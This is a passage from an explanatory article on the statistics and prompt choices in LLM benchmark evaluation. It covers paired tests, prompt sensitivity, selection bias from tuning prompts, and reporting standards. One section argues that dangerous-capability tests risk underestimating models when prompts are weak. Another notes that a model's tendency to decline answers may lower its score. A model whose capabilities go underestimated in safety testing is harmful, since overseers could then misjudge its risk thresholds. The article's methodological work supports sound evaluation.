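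Keller and colleagues separate these sources of variation with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question from all the answers at once. This method could treat the word and the sentence in the Swedish test as separate sources of difficulty. It requires more assumptions than a simple average but usually gives narrower intervals.

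### Comparing answers to the same items

Evaluators should make a paired comparison of two descriptions, checking the model's two answers to each item against each other before totaling the results. Larson and Leach did this for scanned documents. The table shows how Llama 4 Maverick's answers changed when dataset-specific definitions were added to the category names.

| | Right with definitions | Wrong with definitions |
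|---|---|---|
| Right with names only | about 24,660 | 1,285 |
| Wrong with names only | 3,654 | about 8,770 |

McNemar's test uses only the 4,939 pages that Llama got right with one prompt and wrong with the other, because the rest don't show which prompt is better. If the definitions made no difference, we would expect Llama to get about 2,470 of these pages right with each prompt, with a standard deviation of 35. It got 3,654 right with the definitions, which is 34 standard deviations above an even split.

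The gain is 3,654 minus 1,285, divided by 38,377 pages, or 6.17 points, with a paired 95% interval of 5.82 to 6.53. Treating the two scores as independent would widen the margin from 0.35 to 0.64 points, and an evaluator would then need more than three times as many pages for the same precision.

On the smaller set of newer documents, Llama classified 24 pages correctly only when given the definitions and 19 only when given the names. If chance alone decided which description worked on each of these 43 pages, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

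When evaluators test many pairs of prompts, some differences will look significant by chance. Larson and Leach made 12 comparisons on each test set and corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which sets a stricter standard when there are more comparisons. On the newer documents, generic definitions lowered Llama's accuracy by 1.40 points, with an interval from -2.60 to -0.19. That loss would count as significant on its own, but it is not significant after the correction, which gives a p-value of 0.20.

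McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent. The scanned pages include repeated forms, which are not independent, so the true margin is probably somewhat wider than 0.35 points. Pooling answers from several models or prompts also makes the calculated margin too narrow. In the Swedish test, ten models and two prompts produced 27,320 answers from only 1,366 sentences. Kamal and colleagues use a method that groups all the answers to a question, so that 20 answers to one question do not count as 20 independent observations.

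For a macro-average, the evaluator can calculate the paired difference and its error for each word, then combine them with the formula above. This requires each sentence's result under both prompts.

### Fixed prompts, best prompts and the spread

A narrow interval around a score is useful only if the score measures what the evaluator wants to know. Giving every model the same prompt shows how they compare under one condition. Each model's score with its best prompt is a better estimate of what it can do, and the spread of its scores over several prompts shows how much the result depends on the evaluator's choice of prompt.

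In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) recommends scoring all models by the same rules. According to the guide, whether all models should also get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. If a prompt works badly for a model, the result is weak evidence of what that model could do with a suitable one.

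Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argue in *State of What Art?* that evaluators should use many instruction templates and choose a summary measure that suits their purpose. They propose that developers interested in robustness use the average score over a large collection of prompts, and that people choosing a model to build on use each model's score on its best prompt. These measures changed both the scores and the rankings of models.

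An average can hide an occasional very bad result, so the lowest and highest scores are worth reporting too. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports a worst score of 0.742, an average of 0.785 and a best of 0.804 across prompt templates. The worst template is more than twice as far from the average as the best one. The gap between best and worst tends to grow as evaluators add prompts, so the standard deviation is easier to compare between studies.

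### Why a weak prompt is dangerous in a safety test

Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability, such as hacking, need the best prompt they can find. A model that succeeds has the capability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given a poor prompt.

Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on some test, and a model's scores matched Claude's in Swedish. The model would score 77.8% with the weaker description and 85.5% with the better one, so whether it needed the safeguards would depend on which description the developer used. The higher score would be the relevant one, because somebody who wanted to misuse the model could keep trying prompts until one worked.

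The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its work on elicitation helps to avoid underestimating models and supports more accurate claims about risk thresholds. It also acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best prompt for one model will be best for another. Even after a long search, the highest score found is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

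A definition in the prompt can also contain knowledge that a user would not have, in which case the score measures the model and the definition together. An evaluator may want that score when assessing an attacker with expert help, but the report has to state what information the model received.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Searching for the best prompt introduces an error in the opposite direction. Suppose an evaluator tries ten equally good prompts on the Swedish test, and any two of them differ in correctness on 10% of sentences. The top prompt will come first by luck, and will score about 1.1 points higher on average than it would on new sentences. With 20 prompts, the gap grows to about 1.4 points. On a test of only 100 items, the best of ten prompts would score more than 3 points too high.

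The solution is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The International Network calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its guide suggests dividing a test into three separate parts:

- an exploratory set of two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- a tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts and settings;
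- an evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, for the final score only.

The guide calls these shares a rule of thumb, and they would suit the Swedish test badly. Reserving only a quarter of the 1,366 sentences for the final score would roughly double the standard error and leave about three sentences for *fylla*. An evaluator could instead choose the prompt on the 7,790 training sentences and keep the whole test set for the final score.

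An evaluator who rewrites the definitions during tuning would have to set aside whole words, not just separate sentences, to show that definitions help with words not used in tuning. A clearer definition of *ledning* may help with new sentences containing *ledning*, but that improvement is no evidence that definitions help with other words.

Improving definitions after reading the test items is also a form of selection. Larson and Leach revised their criteria while reviewing the whole collection, including the 40,000 test pages. This can hardly have inflated the gain much with 16 short definitions and so many pages, but it would be a serious flaw in a test with a few hundred items.

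### The case for several prompts

A single prompt may be unusually good or bad for a particular model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) documents this for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare. It sets the models' published scores on a public benchmark, MTEB, against their scores with many other prompts. On a task about the sentiment of tweets, the published scores of the BGE models are near the bottom of the range, which the paper calls "prompt deflation". Qwen 3 shows the opposite, "prompt inflation", on a search task called MIRACL.

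A lucky prompt can also make a new method look better than it is. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) examines models that produce text by filling in many words at once over several rounds. It tests one of them on school mathematics problems, using four templates with the same meaning. Accuracy depended far more on the template than on the confidence threshold, a setting in the method under test.

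A reworded prompt therefore makes a good control. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares ways of scoring multiple-choice tests, such as letting models decline to answer or rule out wrong options. Before concluding that a scoring method changed the ranking of 31 models, the researchers measured how much the ranking changed when they only rephrased the ordinary prompt. Several scoring methods changed the ranking more than rephrasing did. A Swedish version of this control would test both the neighbour lists and the definitions in the same three differently worded prompts. Evaluators could then compare the gain from definitions directly with the effect of rewording.

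In *Check The Scoreboard*, Command R+, one of Johansson's ten models, often declined to answer when the instructions allowed it. If it also often replied that no sense fitted in the Swedish test, its 43.1% with neighbour lists partly reflects caution rather than ignorance of Swedish.

### Objections to using several prompts

The most obvious objection is cost, which is a real problem for large tests. Larson and Leach left their four language models out of one experiment because of the expense. The objection is weak for short tests, since running 20 prompts with definitions on the Swedish test would have cost about $71 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at Johansson's prices.

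Evaluators with a larger test can run the extra prompts on a random sample of it, since a few hundred items are enough to detect a difference of several points. Researchers have also worked on methods that take less compute, including Polo and colleagues in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, which Hua and colleagues cite.

The choice of prompts is arbitrary because there is no natural population of prompts to sample from. An evaluator can lower the average accuracy by adding clumsy prompts or raise it by leaving them out. Using a single prompt is just as arbitrary, and it hides how much the result depends on the choice. Evaluators can limit this freedom by fixing the list of prompts before the test and publishing it.

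Evaluators should also report the results for each kind of prompt change separately, as Kamal and colleagues recommend, because an overall average would depend on how many prompts of each kind they included.

The most important objection to averaging scores across prompts with and without definitions is that the prompts may contain unequal information. Claude's average over neighbour lists and definitions is 81.7%, but this doesn't match any situation a user would meet, because people either have definitions or they don't. Evaluators should average only over prompts that give the model the same information, and report the scores for different descriptions side by side.

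### Official guidance and a worked example

Government guidance now covers much of this, but not how evaluators should describe answer options. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published in January 2026 and open for comment until the end of March, sets out preliminary, voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results.

The International Network's guide builds on that draft and is more specific about elicitation. It asks evaluators to record every prompt change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep the full replies, run several trials per item, report uncertainty, and name the provider, because the same model may give different results when different companies run it. For tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the guide refers readers to a protocol from METR, an independent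 evaluator.

The guide's examples of useful prompt changes are clearer instructions, better formatting and different settings for reasoning effort. It does not mention how fully a prompt explains the answer options, although the results from Swedish and from the scanned documents suggest this can matter more than formatting. An evaluator who followed the guide could still publish a score without the definitions used in the prompt.

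The table shows what a fuller report could look like, using Larson and Leach's results for Llama 4 Maverick.

| What to report | Llama 4 Maverick on scanned documents |
|---|---|
| Model and access | Through Amazon Bedrock, April 2026 |
| Test items | 38,377 pages with readable text, 16 categories, original labels |
| Exact option text | All 16 entries for each prompt. For "budget": the name alone; the name with a dictionary definition; the name with a list of document types that includes checks |
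| Source of definitions | Generic: written without reference to the collection. Dataset-specific: based on what the collection contains |
| Accuracy | Names 67.6%, generic definitions 67.8%, dataset-specific definitions 73.8% |
| Paired difference from names, with 95% interval | Generic +0.16 points (-0.09 to +0.40), dataset-specific +6.17 points (+5.82 to +6.53) |
| Answers that changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong | Generic 1,207 and 1,147, dataset-specific 3,654 and 1,285 |
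| Unreadable answers | Counted as wrong. 278 pages had one with at least one of the three prompts. Without these pages, the dataset-specific gain is 5.80 points |
| Same descriptions, different instructions | Not reported |
| Repeated runs | Not reported |

A small part of the gain from dataset-specific definitions may come from replies that were easier to read rather than from better classification. The definitions produced 2,369 more correct answers than the names alone, and about 160 of these came from the 278 pages with an unreadable reply.

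A table for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Swedish test would have more gaps. Johansson gives both scores and the source of the definitions, but prints both descriptions for only one of the 37 words, *öppna*. Readers can't check whether the definitions of *ledning* or *program* are vague, calculate a paired interval, or count the replies of 0. If Johansson kept the models' replies, he could fill these gaps without running a model again.
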